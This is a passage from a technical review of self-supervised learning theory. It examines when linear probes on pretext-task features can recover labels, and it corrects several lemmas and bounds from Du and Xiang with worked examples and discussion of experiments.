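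The same error affects their derivation for the partially linear model, where the redundant term a(X1) disappears for inputs from the dropped class. Subtracting the overall mean of X2 does not help, because the dropped class may have a different mean. Subtracting the dropped class's column works only if that column is the same for every x, in which case the intercept absorbs it. Encoding all K classes avoids the problem without changing the substance of the lemma.

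### Why the rank of C(x) is a poor test

Du and Xiang conclude from Proposition 5 that C(x) must have full rank for every x, which means that no class's column is a linear combination of the others. Small examples show that this condition, though based on the right idea, can hold when the label cannot be recovered and fail when it can.

The rank condition gives the right answer when all K columns of C(x) equal the same vector c for every x. C(x) then has rank one, and the features are useless. They equal c for every input, so a probe can do no better than predict how common each class is.

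Now let X2 be the class probabilities plus noise, like a noisy record of a forecast by an expert who saw only X1. Once x is known, the true label does not help predict the forecast, so every column of C(x) equals f*(x), and C(x) again has rank one. But the features are exactly f*(x), so the probe matches it perfectly. Du and Xiang's result still holds because of the vanishing terms. If 1ᵀ is a row of K ones, then C(x) is f*(x)1ᵀ. The matrix I − f*(x)1ᵀ gives zero when applied to the class probabilities, because they sum to one. Adding this matrix to C(x) gives the identity, which has full rank.

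The vanishing terms make the claim true but remove most of its content. At any x where the features are not all zero, some vanishing term gives C(x) full rank, as long as d2 is at least K. The useless constant features therefore pass this test too. The expert's forecast differs from them because its common column changes with x as the class probabilities do, which the rank at a single x cannot show.

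Full rank is not sufficient either. Let X1 be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let the two class probabilities be (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, and let C(x) = (1 + x²) I, which has full rank everywhere. The sum of the two features is 1 + x² and their difference is x + x³. The probe needs x, but any weight on the difference also adds an x³ term that the sum cannot cancel, so matching fails. Dividing each feature by their sum would recover the probabilities exactly, but a linear probe cannot do this because division is not linear.

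The error is small here too. The best linear probe multiplies the difference by about 0.61 and explains 97% of the variance of x. It also correctly classifies every example that f* does, since x + x³ is positive exactly when x is. A wider range of scaling factors would increase the squared error.

### A test with one fixed map

The condition is easiest to use in the form the lemma started from, which requires a single linear map to turn E[X2 | X1 = x] into the class probabilities for every x. We can look for violations without knowing the map. If two weighted averages of feature vectors are equal, the averages of the class probabilities with the same weights must also be equal. A linear probe with an intercept can match the class probabilities exactly if and only if this holds for every such pair of averages. The savanna example fails this test because its colour lies midway between desert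 and forest but its class probabilities do not.

Most real features will fail by some amount, so a graded measure is more useful than a yes or no. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, define one for two equally common classes. Let η(x) be the probability of one class minus the probability of the other. The captured posterior energy B is the average square of the best linear approximation to η that the features allow. For centred features, the approximation error is simply what is missing:

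$$b = E[\eta(X)^2] - B.$$

In the example with the scaling factor 1 + x², B is 97% of E[η²]. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix does not change B, just as A makes no difference in Lemma 6.

Luthra and colleagues also bound the error of a very simple classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average features are closer. Suppose there are r features, uncorrelated and with unit variance, and n labels divided equally between the classes. The expected error rate is then at most

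$$1 - B + \frac{2(r-B)}{n} + \frac{1-B}{1-B+nB}.$$

With r = 10 and n = 200, the bound is 19% when B = 0.9. When B = 0.5 it is 60%, which is worse than guessing, so it gives no guarantee. The missing energy 1 − B acts as the floor because more labels reduce only the other two terms.

They measured B on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, using encoders trained by several self-supervised methods. The most recoverable attributes came close to B = 1 with a moderate number of features, while the average over all 40 was clearly lower. The error of the simple classifier fell as B rose, and it stayed below the bound in every configuration they evaluated. The same features can match one label almost exactly and another poorly, so a good result on one downstream task is weak evidence about the next. B can be low either because the features lost the attribute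 or because the photograph never determined it. In the second case, E[η²] is also small and no other method would do much better.

A similar condition appears in methods that predict a learned summary of an observation instead of its pixels. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, consider observations that mix a signal with noise private to each observation, where only the signal is predictable from the context. They prove that, at the optimum of a common training objective and with Gaussian predictions, the signal is a fixed linear function of the features plus a constant. Their main structural requirement is that some contexts shift the expected signal in enough linearly independent directions to cover every dimension of the signal. This matches the requirement that differences between class means be linearly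 independent, with contexts in place of classes.

In the simulations, the signal had between 5 and 20 dimensions, and a nonlinear network mixed it with 15 dimensions of noise. With the two best methods of keeping the features spread out during training, a linear map recovered the signal with an R² of at least 0.98 at every size. With the worst method, R² was 0.83 for 5 dimensions and 0.44 for 20, so the condition on the data does not guarantee good recovery if training stops short of the optimum. Even perfect recovery of the signal does not guarantee that a linear map can recover the label. For instance, if the label depends on whether the signal is large in any direction, it is not a linear function of the signal, and b is above zero.

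### The same data with a different target

Whether the label is recoverable depends on the pretext target as much as on the data. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) shows this in a model where each example has d coordinates. A single hidden number, the signal, influences all the coordinates, and each coordinate has independent noise with a different variance. The label is the sign of the signal. The pretrained model can keep only one feature, a weighted sum of the coordinates.

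If the pretext task is to reconstruct the whole input, the best single feature is the direction of largest variance, which is what principal component analysis (PCA) finds. If the task is to predict hidden coordinates from visible ones, a coordinate's private noise earns nothing, since no other coordinate can predict it. Suppose there are three coordinates. Two of them have variance 2 and covariance 1 because they share the signal, and the third is pure noise with variance 10:

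$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

PCA keeps the third coordinate because no mixture of the other two has variance above 3. The reward for masked prediction uses only the off-diagonal entries, and it is highest for the equal mixture of the first two coordinates, which contains the signal.

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove a general version for a linear model as the number of unlabelled examples, m, and the number of coordinates, d, grow together. Once m/d exceeds some constant, the feature learned by masked prediction stays aligned with the signal. Under further conditions on how unequal the noise is across coordinates, the alignment of the PCA feature shrinks to zero at every fixed ratio, so a probe on that feature ends up no better than chance, however many labels it has. When every coordinate is equally noisy, the advantage disappears, and calculations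 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, give both approaches the same threshold. The setting is artificial, with one feature and one signal, but it isolates the effect of the choice of target.

### Class means that are nearly dependent

A pretext task can satisfy the condition exactly and still be nearly useless. Suppose there are three classes, desert, forest and savanna, and the average savanna colour is (125, 130, 85). The midpoint between the desert and forest averages is (125, 130, 75), so the savanna average differs from it only by ten units of blue. That difference makes the three means distinguishable, and with perfect features b is zero.

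But the pretext model that produces the features makes errors. To tell a savanna from a photograph that could equally well be a desert or a forest, the probe must raise the savanna's probability by 0.1 for every extra unit of blue. If the pretext model's prediction of blue is off by 5 units, the estimated probability is off by 0.5. If the savanna were 100 units of blue from the midpoint between desert and forest, instead of 10, the same error would change the probability by only 0.05, and the squared error would be 100 times smaller.

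This is the magnification by 1/β² in the theorem of Lee and colleagues. Here β is small because one class mean nearly coincides with a mixture of the others, even though the class means are long, whereas in the earlier illustration β was small because a class mean was short. One badly placed class is enough to make β small, since β reflects the worst-separated combination of classes. If the pretext error ε_pre² falls in proportion to 1/m, the badly placed savanna class needs 100 times as many unlabelled examples as the well-placed one to reach the same accuracy.

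The damage is limited because a probe with enough labels gives little weight to a feature direction that is mostly error. The probe then stops separating savannas from uncertain photographs, and loses at most the variance of the savanna's probability. Ridge regression tends to reduce that weight with fewer labels, because the direction that singles out savannas has little variance.

*Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (2022) gives a related result for language models pretrained to identify a word among about 30,000 word pieces. The final layer has one list of weights for each word piece. The paper measures diversity by the least singular value of that layer, which is close to zero when some direction in the features has almost no effect on any of the predictions. Pretraining can hardly correct errors along that direction, and a downstream label may depend on it. If the least singular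 value is large, pretraining on this single task provably reduces the number of labels that downstream tasks need. Unlike C(x), the final layer can be inspected after training.

### Triangles, circles and pentagons

Du and Xiang tested the rank condition on pictures of simple shapes with random sizes and positions. The pretext task was to predict whether a picture had been rotated by 0 or 90 degrees, and the downstream task was to name the shape. They pretrained a small convolutional network on 20,000 pictures, froze it and fitted a ridge regression on its features. They compared this with a network of the same design trained only on the labelled pictures. Both methods had between 10 and 100 labels, plus rotated copies of the labelled pictures. They repeated the comparison 50 times.

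One version of the task used triangles and pairs of touching circles. Pretraining was consistently more accurate than supervised learning up to about 60 labels, after which its accuracy improved more slowly. In the other version, which used triangles and pentagons, pretraining had almost no advantage at any number of labels.

Du and Xiang attribute the difference to the rank condition. In their account, the network works out a triangle's orientation from its edges and corners, and the orientation of a pair of circles from their curves, so the two columns of C(x) are quite different. A pentagon also has edges and corners, so its column is nearly the same as the triangle's. They supported this with heatmaps of the parts of each picture that contributed most to the rotation prediction, but did not measure the rank of C(x).

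The explanation plausibly describes what the network learned, but the lemma can't explain the difference between the two cases, because a clean picture already determines the shape it shows. Given a picture of a triangle, the column of C(x) for pentagons would be the average rotation of pentagon pictures identical to this one. There are none, so that column can be anything, and the rank of C(x) has no definite value.

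Under the fixed-map form of the condition, exact matching fails as badly as it can for both pairs of shapes. The ideal feature, E[X2 | X1], is the rotation angle, so a triangle, a pentagon and a pair of circles rotated by the same angle all have the same feature value. Since the rotation was random, the angle carries no information about the shape.

The probe did well on triangles and circles because it used the 12,544 outputs of the network's second convolutional layer, which contain much more than the angle, rather than E[X2 | X1]. Lee and colleagues' argument for using an encoder's output does not cover this case, because it needs an invertible decoder, and nothing can recover 12,544 numbers from one angle. The experiment is better evidence for the looser idea that a pretext task helps when the network has to treat the classes differently to solve it. But it lacks a third comparison, the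 same ridge regression on a frozen network with random weights. Without it, some of the advantage on triangles and circles could come from using convolutional features, pretrained or not.

### A perfect match that saves nothing

Exact matching removes the floor b from the pretrained model's error, but it does not by itself make the estimation error smaller than supervised learning's, as a Gaussian example from Du and Xiang shows. Let X1, X2 and a numerical label Y be jointly Gaussian, with d1 numbers in X1 and at least as many in X2. The learned features are then a linear function of X1. If the covariance matrix of X2 and X1 has its maximum rank, d1, the features determine X1 completely, so a linear probe can express the best predictor of Y and b is zero.

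The features keep all the information in X1 but do not reduce its dimension. Each is an invertible linear function of the other, so least squares on the features makes exactly the same predictions as least squares on X1, for every labelled sample. Both have an excess risk of about σ²d1/n, so the unlabelled data gives no improvement at any n. Suppose instead that X2 depends on X1 only through five linear combinations, and that the best predictor of Y is a function of those five. The features can still represent the best predictor exactly, and the probe's excess risk falls to about 5σ²/n.

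## Measuring the redundancy and counting the labels it costs

In the Gaussian example, pretraining saved no labels because the features varied in as many directions as the input did. A probe needs few labels only if the features vary in few directions. The label accounts for only a few of the directions, and redundancy accounts for the rest.

Suppose a model is trained to fill in a hidden patch of animal photographs, and the label is the species. If the patch includes some background, the model does better when its features encode the colour of the grass, the height of the horizon and the strength of the light. This information is redundant even when it is evidence about the species, since the class probabilities f*(x) already take into account that, for example, cows often stand on grass. Du and Xiang expect simple backgrounds such as sky, grassland or a beach to add few directions, and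 backgrounds crowded with other objects to add many.

### Counting directions

Let C̃ be the average of the encoding matrix C(x) over all inputs. The learned features then split into two parts:

$$E[X_2 \mid X_1 = x] = \tilde{C} f^*(x) + z(x), \qquad z(x) = (C(x) - \tilde{C})\, f^*(x).$$

The class probabilities sum to one, so the C̃f*(x) part varies in at most K − 1 directions, however many coordinates X2 has. These are the label dimensions. The other part, z(x), is the centred redundancy. Suppose it factors as

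$$C(x) - \tilde{C} = B\, g(x),$$

where B is a fixed matrix with s columns and g(x) can be any function of x. Then z(x) is always a mixture of the s columns of B, and the features vary in at most K − 1 + s directions. In the overexposed photographs of deserts, forests and seas, s is 1 and the column of B is (1, 1, 1). Evening light adds a second column, (1, 0, −1).

The same B has to work for every input. For any one photograph, C(x) − C̃ has only K columns, so its rank is at most K. But the columns can point in different directions for different photographs, and s counts the directions across all photographs.

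If the match is exact, the probe's excess risk is about σ²(K − 1 + s)/n, compared with σ²d/n for supervised least squares on d features. With three classes, d = 100 and redundancy of rank s = 5, the supervised excess risk is about 14 times the probe's (100/7). The ratio falls to 2 at s = 48 and to 1 at s = 98, where pretraining has no advantage.

Teng and colleagues give a simple example of how redundancy increases the number of labels needed. If the pretext target consists of 50 coordinates of the input and the label consists of two of those 50, the features have 48 redundant directions. The probe then needs on the order of 50 labels, instead of the few it would need for two directions.

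### The error left after s directions

Real redundancy rarely has an exact low rank, so Du and Xiang measure how well s directions can approximate it. Their low-rank approximation error is

$$\epsilon_s = \min_{B,\,g}\; \frac{1}{d_2}\, E\,\big\| \big(C(X_1) - \tilde{C} - B\,g(X_1)\big) f^*(X_1) \big\|^2,$$

where B has s columns. Dividing by d2 makes it an average per coordinate of X2. Raising s can only lower ε_s, but each extra direction is one more for the probe to estimate.

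Du and Xiang write that the minimisers have no closed form, and they leave further study of ε_s to future work. But ε_s itself does have a fairly simple formula, because g can be any function of x. For a fixed B, we can choose g(x) so that B g(x) f*(x) is the point closest to z(x) among all mixtures of the columns of B. The only remaining choice is which s directions the columns should span, and the best ones are those in which z(x) has the largest mean square. If ν1 ≥ ν2 ≥ … are the eigenvalues of E[z zᵀ], then

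$$\epsilon_s = \frac{1}{d_2} \sum_{j > s} \nu_j.$$

This is principal component analysis applied to the redundancy without subtracting its mean. z(x) is hard to compute in practice because it depends on the class probabilities and the columns of C(x), which nobody observes directly.

Suppose X2 has d2 = 20 coordinates and there are K = 3 classes. The redundancy has mean squares of 20, 10, 6, 4 and 2 in its five strongest directions, and a total mean square of 2 spread evenly over 13 weak ones. The last column below gives the number of directions counted in Du and Xiang's error bound, (1 + ε_s)(K − 1 + s) + ε_s d2, which is explained in the section on least squares.

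| s | ε_s | Directions charged for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 14.0 |

The user of the bound may pick any s, and here the best choice is 5, where the strong directions end.

With s = 0 there is no B, and ε_0 is the average squared size of the redundancy. It is zero if X1 does not change the average of X2 once the label is known, so it is closely related to ε_CI², which Lee and colleagues use when there is no hidden variable. Lee and colleagues average X2 for each class over the inputs of that class, while Du and Xiang average each column of C(x) over all inputs. The two measures agree, apart from the factor 1/d2, when C(X1) is independent of the label. Du and Xiang's version has no definite value for clean images, for the same reason that the rank of C(x) had none for the triangles and pentagons.

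### Two cases where the rank is easy to find

When X1, X2 and a numerical label are jointly Gaussian, the features are MX1 for a fixed matrix M, and Du and Xiang replace the definition by

$$\epsilon_s = \min_{\text{rank}(B) = s} \big\| (M - B)\, \Sigma_{11}^{1/2} \big\|^2,$$

where Σ11 is the covariance matrix of X1. (This version does not divide by d2, and it does not set the label's own direction aside, so s counts that too.) It is a weighted low-rank approximation problem, since errors in M matter more along directions in which X1 varies a lot.

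Weighted low-rank approximation has no closed form when every entry of the matrix has its own weight, as Dutta and Li (2015) explain in *On a Problem of Weighted Low Rank Approximation of Matrices*. That general problem is NP-hard, according to *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025). The Gaussian problem is much easier because the weight multiplies the whole matrix from one side. Setting D = BΣ11^{1/2} turns it into an ordinary low-rank approximation of MΣ11^{1/2}, which a singular value decomposition solves. Statisticians call this problem reduced-rank regression. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, prove one closed form for it and show that two older ones, from 1975 and 2012, give the same answer.

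Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain why truncating M itself fails. Suppose one feature is 3 times an input with variance 0.01, and the other is 1 times an independent input with variance 1. Truncating M to rank one keeps the larger coefficient, 3, and discards the feature with variance 1, whereas keeping that feature would lose only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The truncation should instead be based on the variance of the predictions. In the Gaussian case, ε_s is therefore the sum of the feature variances beyond the s largest, and unlabelled data is enough to estimate it.

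Smoothness is another route to low rank. If X1 is a single number and the entries of C(x) change smoothly with it, a second-order Taylor expansion around a point a gives

$$C(x) \approx C(a) + C'(a)(x - a) + \tfrac{1}{2} C''(a)(x - a)^2.$$

For two classes, with one of them dropped from the label vector, C(x) is a single column, and C(x) − C̃ is close to a combination of C′(a) and C″(a), so s = 2 is enough for a good approximation. Du and Xiang choose a so that C(a) = C̃, which is generally impossible when C(x) has several entries. For example, if C(x) = (x, x²) and x is uniform between −1 and 1, the average is (0, 1/3), which C(x) never equals. The conclusion still holds without this condition, because subtracting the averages of (x − a) and (x − a)² removes the constant and leaves the same two directions.

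The accuracy of the approximation depends on how far X1 is from a. If the third derivative of an entry is at most 1, the error in that entry is at most about 0.02 when X1 stays within 0.5 of a, but it can reach 1.3 at a distance of 2. The number of directions grows quickly with the dimension of X1. Ten input coordinates give 10 linear terms and 55 distinct quadratic ones, so s can be as large as 65. For a picture with thousands of visible pixels, smoothness alone gives no useful bound on s.

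### Redundancy that points along the label

A small ε_s should mean a small approximation error b, since a probe can remove a few directions of redundancy. Du and Xiang's Lemma 7 makes this precise. With the report's letters, it says

$$b \le 2\big(K - 1 + E\|Y - f^*\|^2\big) \min_W \Big( \|I - W\tilde{C}\|^2 + \|WB\|^2 + \epsilon_s \|W\|^2 \Big).$$

The three terms account for the error from distorting the class probabilities, failing to remove redundancy, and using large weights that magnify whatever the s directions did not capture. By the lemma, the right-hand side is zero when ε_s = 0.

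That last claim is false in general. To make the first two terms zero, a probe needs WC̃ = I and WB = 0 at the same time. Du and Xiang argue that such a W exists because C̃ and B together have at most d2 columns. But the columns of B must also be linearly independent of the columns of C̃, which the column count does not guarantee.

Suppose there are only two classes, desert and forest, with average background colours (200, 170, 110) and (50, 90, 40). These differ by (150, 80, 70), and a dusty haze shifts every photograph by a varying amount in that direction. A clear photograph that is equally likely to be either class then has the same features as one that is certainly forest but that haze has shifted by half the difference. The redundancy has rank one, so ε_1 = 0, yet no linear probe can separate the two photographs. If the haze varies as much as the class probability and is unrelated to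 it, the best probe explains half the variance of the class probability, and more labels cannot improve on that.

Du and Xiang introduce the factorisation under the assumption of exact matching, where the problem does not arise because, by Lemma 6, the redundancy lies in its own directions. The definition of ε_s drops that assumption and allows any B. We can therefore tell from a low ε_s how many directions the probe has to estimate, but we have to check separately whether the label can be recovered from them.

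The lemma has another slip. Since ε_s is an average over d2 coordinates, the total squared error is d2ε_s, but the proof uses ε_s. To see why it matters, add 1,000 blank pixels to a pretext target that had 20. The features carry exactly the same information, so b is unchanged, while ε_s falls by a factor of 51 and the lemma's last term falls with it. When some W does satisfy both WC̃ = I and WB = 0, a corrected bound takes one line. The probe's error is then just W times the part of the features that the s directions missed, so

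$$b \le d_2\, \epsilon_s\, \|W\|^2.$$

With d2 = 20, ε_s = 0.1 and ‖W‖² = 0.01, b is at most 0.02. If the class means are close to the directions of the redundancy, W must be large to separate the means, and the bound grows. This is the same magnification as the 1/β² in the theorem of Lee and colleagues.

### What least squares pays

Du and Xiang's Theorem 9 bounds the excess risk of a least-squares probe. It assumes that the pretext model has learned E[X2 | X1] perfectly, so the number of unlabelled examples m does not appear. If n is well above d2, then with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

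$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim b + (1 + \epsilon_s)\frac{(K - 1 + s)\,\sigma^2}{n} + \epsilon_s \frac{d_2\, \sigma^2}{n}.$$

When ε_s is zero, n only needs to be well above K − 1 + s, and the estimation error is of order σ²(K − 1 + s)/n. This extends the result of Lee and colleagues to redundancy that violates conditional independence.

The proof runs as follows.

1. Split the excess risk into b and the gap between the fitted probe and the best linear probe.
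2. Write the features as a low-rank part, which varies in K − 1 + s directions, plus a leftover with average squared size ε_s per coordinate.
3. The fitted probe has the smallest squared error on the n labelled examples, so its error there is no larger than the best linear probe's. Rearranging this inequality shows that the fitted probe can differ from the best one only as far as the label noise happens to line up with the features.
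4. Noise of variance σ² on n labels has length about σ√n, but only about σ√k of it falls inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace. So the low-rank part of the features can pick up about σ√(K − 1 + s) of noise, and the leftover about σ√d2.
5. The leftover is small, which limits the damage it can do. Du and Xiang's assumptions turn this into a factor of √ε_s. Squaring and dividing by n gives the two noise terms.

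For a two-dimensional label with s = 5 and ε_s = 0.1, the number of directions in the bound is 1.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.7 when d2 = 20, and 7.7 + 100 = 107.7 when d2 = 1,000. Even a small leftover per coordinate dominates the bound when there are many coordinates.

These counts are too optimistic. In least squares, each direction adds σ²/n to the expected error, whether it is weak or strong. If the features vary even slightly in all 20 directions, the total is 20σ²/n, so a bound of 9.7σ²/n cannot be right without some large constant in front. The count also depends on the units of X2. Recording pixel values on a scale ten times finer multiplies ε_s by 100 and raises the count from 9.7 to 277, but it does not change the least-squares predictions.

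The missing constant is in step 5, where Du and Xiang's proof divides ε_s by the smallest non-zero variance of the features. The theorem's notation hides this division. The example with d2 = 20 has 13 directions that contain only leftover. Their total variance is at most 2, so the smallest variance is at most 2/13, or about 0.15. Dividing by it raises the last term from 2 directions to at least 13, which brings the total to at least 7 + 13 = 20. With d2 = 1,000, the same calculation gives at least 7 + 993 = 1,000.

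For plain least squares, the theorem guarantees a reduction in labels only when the redundancy has exactly low rank. When the rank is only approximately low, it guarantees no reduction unless the probe drops the weak directions or uses ridge regression.

Two of the theorem's assumptions also deserve some suspicion. Assumption 3 says that the largest variance of the leftover is comparable to its average variance. Du and Xiang defend it by pointing out that when the features have nearly full rank, most of the leftover's variances are non-zero. But non-zero variances can be very unequal. If one leftover direction has variance 1 and 990 others have 0.001, the largest is about 500 times the average over 1,000 coordinates. (Raising s by one would fix this particular case.)

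Under Assumption 4, neither the low-rank part nor the leftover has a higher rank than the features. The proof then uses the sorted eigenvalues of the covariance matrices to bound one matrix by a multiple of the other in every direction. This does not follow, because sorted eigenvalues don't depend on direction. A quantity that varies only horizontally and one that varies only vertically can have the same eigenvalues, but no multiple of either covariance matrix bounds the other. The argument still works when the features vary in every direction, because each direction then has some variance to compare with. Otherwise, the assumption should require the low-rank part and the leftover to vary only in directions in which the features vary.

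The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the probe's error. Showing that the probe beats supervised learning requires a lower bound on supervised learning's error as well. Mourtada's minimax result provides one for linear predictors, but there is no comparable bound for the neural networks in Du and Xiang's experiments.

### Fewer labels than features

Learned features often number in the thousands while labels number in the hundreds. Theorem 9 then does not apply, and least squares has no unique solution. Ridge regression does, and its cost depends on the effective dimension,

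$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda},$$

where μ_j are the variances of the features along their principal directions and λ is the ridge penalty. Each direction counts as the fraction of its slope that ridge keeps.

Suppose seven directions have variance 100 and the other 993 have variance 0.1, so that ε_5 is about 0.1 again. With λ = 10, the strong directions contribute 6.4 and the weak ones 9.8, which gives an effective dimension of 16.2 out of 1,000.

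Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression*, show that two versions of this count matter. The sum above determines how many labels are needed before the estimate is stable. The sum of the squared fractions determines the prediction error from label noise, which is about σ² times that sum divided by n. The 993 weak directions add only 993 × 0.0099² ≈ 0.1 to the second sum, which totals 5.9, so 200 labels leave a noise error of about 0.03σ². Ridge also introduces bias, because it keeps only 91% of each slope along the strong directions. If the label depends only on those directions, the squared bias is 0.8% of the variance of the best predictor.

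Hsu and colleagues' guarantee requires at least about 700 labels for 95% confidence in this example, and the corresponding guarantee for least squares on all 1,000 features requires at least 66,000. Both numbers reflect loose constants more than real requirements. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) gives a sharper, asymptotic formula, which replaces λ with a slightly larger value and multiplies the noise error by 1/(1 − q/n), where q is the squared count at that value. With q near 6 and n = 200, the factor is only 1.03, but the error grows without bound as q approaches n.

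Du and Xiang's Corollary 11 carries this over to pretraining. Under suitable conditions, and with high probability,

$$\text{excess risk} \le b + E\|(W_\lambda - W^*)X\|^2 + O\!\left(\frac{K - 1 + s}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{\epsilon_s}{\lambda}\Big)\tilde{\sigma}^2\right).$$

Here X is the learned features, W* is the best linear probe and W_λ is the ridge probe with unlimited labels, so the middle term is the ridge bias. The noise level σ̃² adds that bias and the ridge probe's approximation error to σ². The number of labels now has to be well above K − 1 + s but can be far below d2.

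The corollary rests on the claim that d_λ is at most a constant times (1 + ε_s/λ)(K − 1 + s), and here too a factor of d2 has gone missing. In the example the formula gives 7.07 before the constant, while the true effective dimension is 16.2. With 10,000 features instead of 1,000, and the same variances, the formula still gives 7.07 and the true value is 105, so no fixed constant can work. A safe replacement is

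$$d_\lambda \le (K - 1 + s) + \frac{d_2\, \epsilon_s}{\lambda}.$$

The bound holds because each of the K − 1 + s strongest directions counts for at most one, each remaining direction counts for at most μ_j/λ, and the remaining variances sum to at most d2ε_s. In the example, the bound is 17. Because the noise error depends on squared fractions, the slip does less harm to the corollary's last term than to its sufficient number of labels.

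The ridge penalty λ must be between the variance of the leftover and that of the directions that carry the label. If the strong directions in the example had variance 1 instead of 100, no penalty would work well. With λ = 10, ridge would lose 83% of the variance it needs to predict. With λ = 0.1, it would lose under 1%, but the effective dimension would be 503, and even the squared count, 254, would exceed the 200 labels. So the redundancy's size relative to the label matters as well as its rank.

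### A simulation with adjustable redundancy

Du and Xiang tested the effect of s on synthetic data with 10 coordinates in X1, 20 in X2 and three classes. The label depends only on whether the length of X1 is below 2.5, between 2.5 and 3.5, or above 3.5. X2 is (A + B g(X1))Y plus Gaussian noise, where A has one column for each of two classes and B has s columns. For the third class, X2 is centred on zero. The entries of g are sine waves in the smallest coordinate of X1, scaled by the largest coordinate.

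They pretrained a small neural network on 10,000 unlabelled pairs and compared its probe with two supervised networks of the same design. One predicted the label from X1 and the other from both X1 and X2. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 test examples.

In the first experiment, s ranged from 1 to 20 with 300 labels. The supervised network on X1 was about equally accurate throughout, as expected, because it does not receive X2. Pretraining was much more accurate at small s, and its advantage shrank as s grew. In the second experiment, the number of labels ranged from 100 to 1,600 with s fixed at 5. The probe was already close to its best accuracy at 100 labels and improved slowly. The supervised network on X1 started to catch up at about 800 labels. The network that also received X2 did not improve consistently with more labels.

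Du and Xiang conclude that a good low-rank approximation is necessary as well as sufficient for pretraining to work. The pattern fits, but the label-counting argument can't explain it. In this simulation X1 determines the label completely, so the label noise σ² is zero and both noise terms in Theorem 9 vanish. For s up to 18, the columns of A and B are almost surely independent, so a probe on perfect features would make no errors with 300 labels, whether s was 1 or 18.

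The decline before s = 18 must therefore come from imperfect features. The pretext network had ten passes over 10,000 noisy examples to learn the waves, and its mistakes matter more when s is large. To read off one class, the probe must use the part of that class's column of A that lies outside the span of B's columns and the other class's column. The average squared length of this part is proportional to 19 − s, so it falls from 14 units at s = 5 to 4 at s = 15. The probe's weights grow to compensate, and the same pretext error does roughly 3.5 times as much damage. At s = 20 the columns of B fill the whole space, and the redundancy generally overlaps with the label as the haze did.

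The simulation is decent evidence that more redundancy hurts, but weak evidence about how many extra labels it requires. Adding label noise, or replacing the learned features with exact ones, would separate the two effects.

### Digits on dots and dashes

For images, Du and Xiang added backgrounds to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The pretext task was again to predict the rotation, using 45,000 images. The downstream task was to identify the digit, with 50, 100, 200 or 400 labelled images for training and 10,000 images for testing.

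One background was a pattern of dots, which looks much the same after a quarter turn and so gives no clue to the rotation. The other was a pattern of dashes, which makes the rotation obvious. The position and spacing of the pattern varied at random from image to image, with spacing between 3 and 8 pixels in one version and between 8 and 15 in the other.

The dots barely affected the pretrained model at any density, while supervised learning got worse as the dots became denser. Even sparse dashes, however, reduced the pretrained model's accuracy, and dense ones reduced it further. The same two patterns behind the triangles, circles and pentagons gave similar results.

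The advantage of pretraining in the dots result has little to do with the rank of the redundancy. With 45,000 images, the pretext network can learn that dots are useless for its task. A supervised network with 50 labels has seen only about five examples of each digit, so it cannot easily tell which marks belong to the digit.

Du and Xiang attribute the result for dashes to poor low-rank approximation, arguing that dense dashes add redundancy that s directions cannot capture. But they did not measure ε_s, and by its definition the dashes should hardly change it, because the ideal feature is a single rotation angle with or without them. As in the experiment with shapes, the probe used a middle layer of the network instead of the ideal feature.

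A simpler explanation is that the dashes let the network solve the pretext task without learning anything about digits. Its representation would then contain less information about the label, which raises b, and extra labels would not fix this.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a linear model that reconstructs its input and can keep only as many features as there are useful components. If the background has five times the variance of the weakest useful component, a model trained on plain reconstruction keeps the background instead of that component, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Adding random noise to the inputs in the same directions as the background, and training the model to remove it, can prevent this. If the inputs are not altered in any other way, the noise needs more than four times the variance of the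 background. A supervised linear model in the same setting learns to ignore the background with enough labelled examples, because the same label appears with many different backgrounds.

Before pretraining, it is worth checking whether the background alone would solve the pretext task. If the dashes are the easiest way to tell which way up a picture is, a practitioner can remove them, randomise their direction independently of the digit's, or choose another pretext task. Any of these takes less work than pretraining first and discovering the problem from the probe.

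## Pretext tasks that compare two views of the same input

The dashes did harm because they revealed the rotation angle, which mattered only because Du and Xiang had picked it as the pretext target. Every method so far needs someone to pick a target, whether a colour, a hidden patch or an angle. Lee and colleagues point out that a model could instead predict some function η(X2) of the hidden part, and that training could also choose η by searching for functions of X2 that are easy to predict from X1.

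Methods that compare two views generally alter each input twice at random, for instance by cropping a photograph and shifting its colours, and train a network to give both altered copies similar features. X1 and X2 are now the two copies, or views. A network that gave every input the same features would meet this requirement perfectly, so these methods need a way to prevent that. Contrastive methods do so by pushing apart the features of copies from different inputs. Others, such as VICReg, require the features to vary across inputs and to be uncorrelated with one another.

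Learning the target matters most when the two copies are nearly identical. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, consider alterations that only add a little noise. The best pixel-by-pixel prediction of one copy is then almost identical to the other copy, so the learned features would reproduce the input.

### The two-view operator

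The conditional expectation operator T takes any function g of the second view and returns its best prediction from the first:

$$(Tg)(x) = E[g(X_2) \mid X_1 = x].$$

The features E[X2 | X1] from the earlier sections are T applied to each coordinate of X2. T does not depend on the choice of target.

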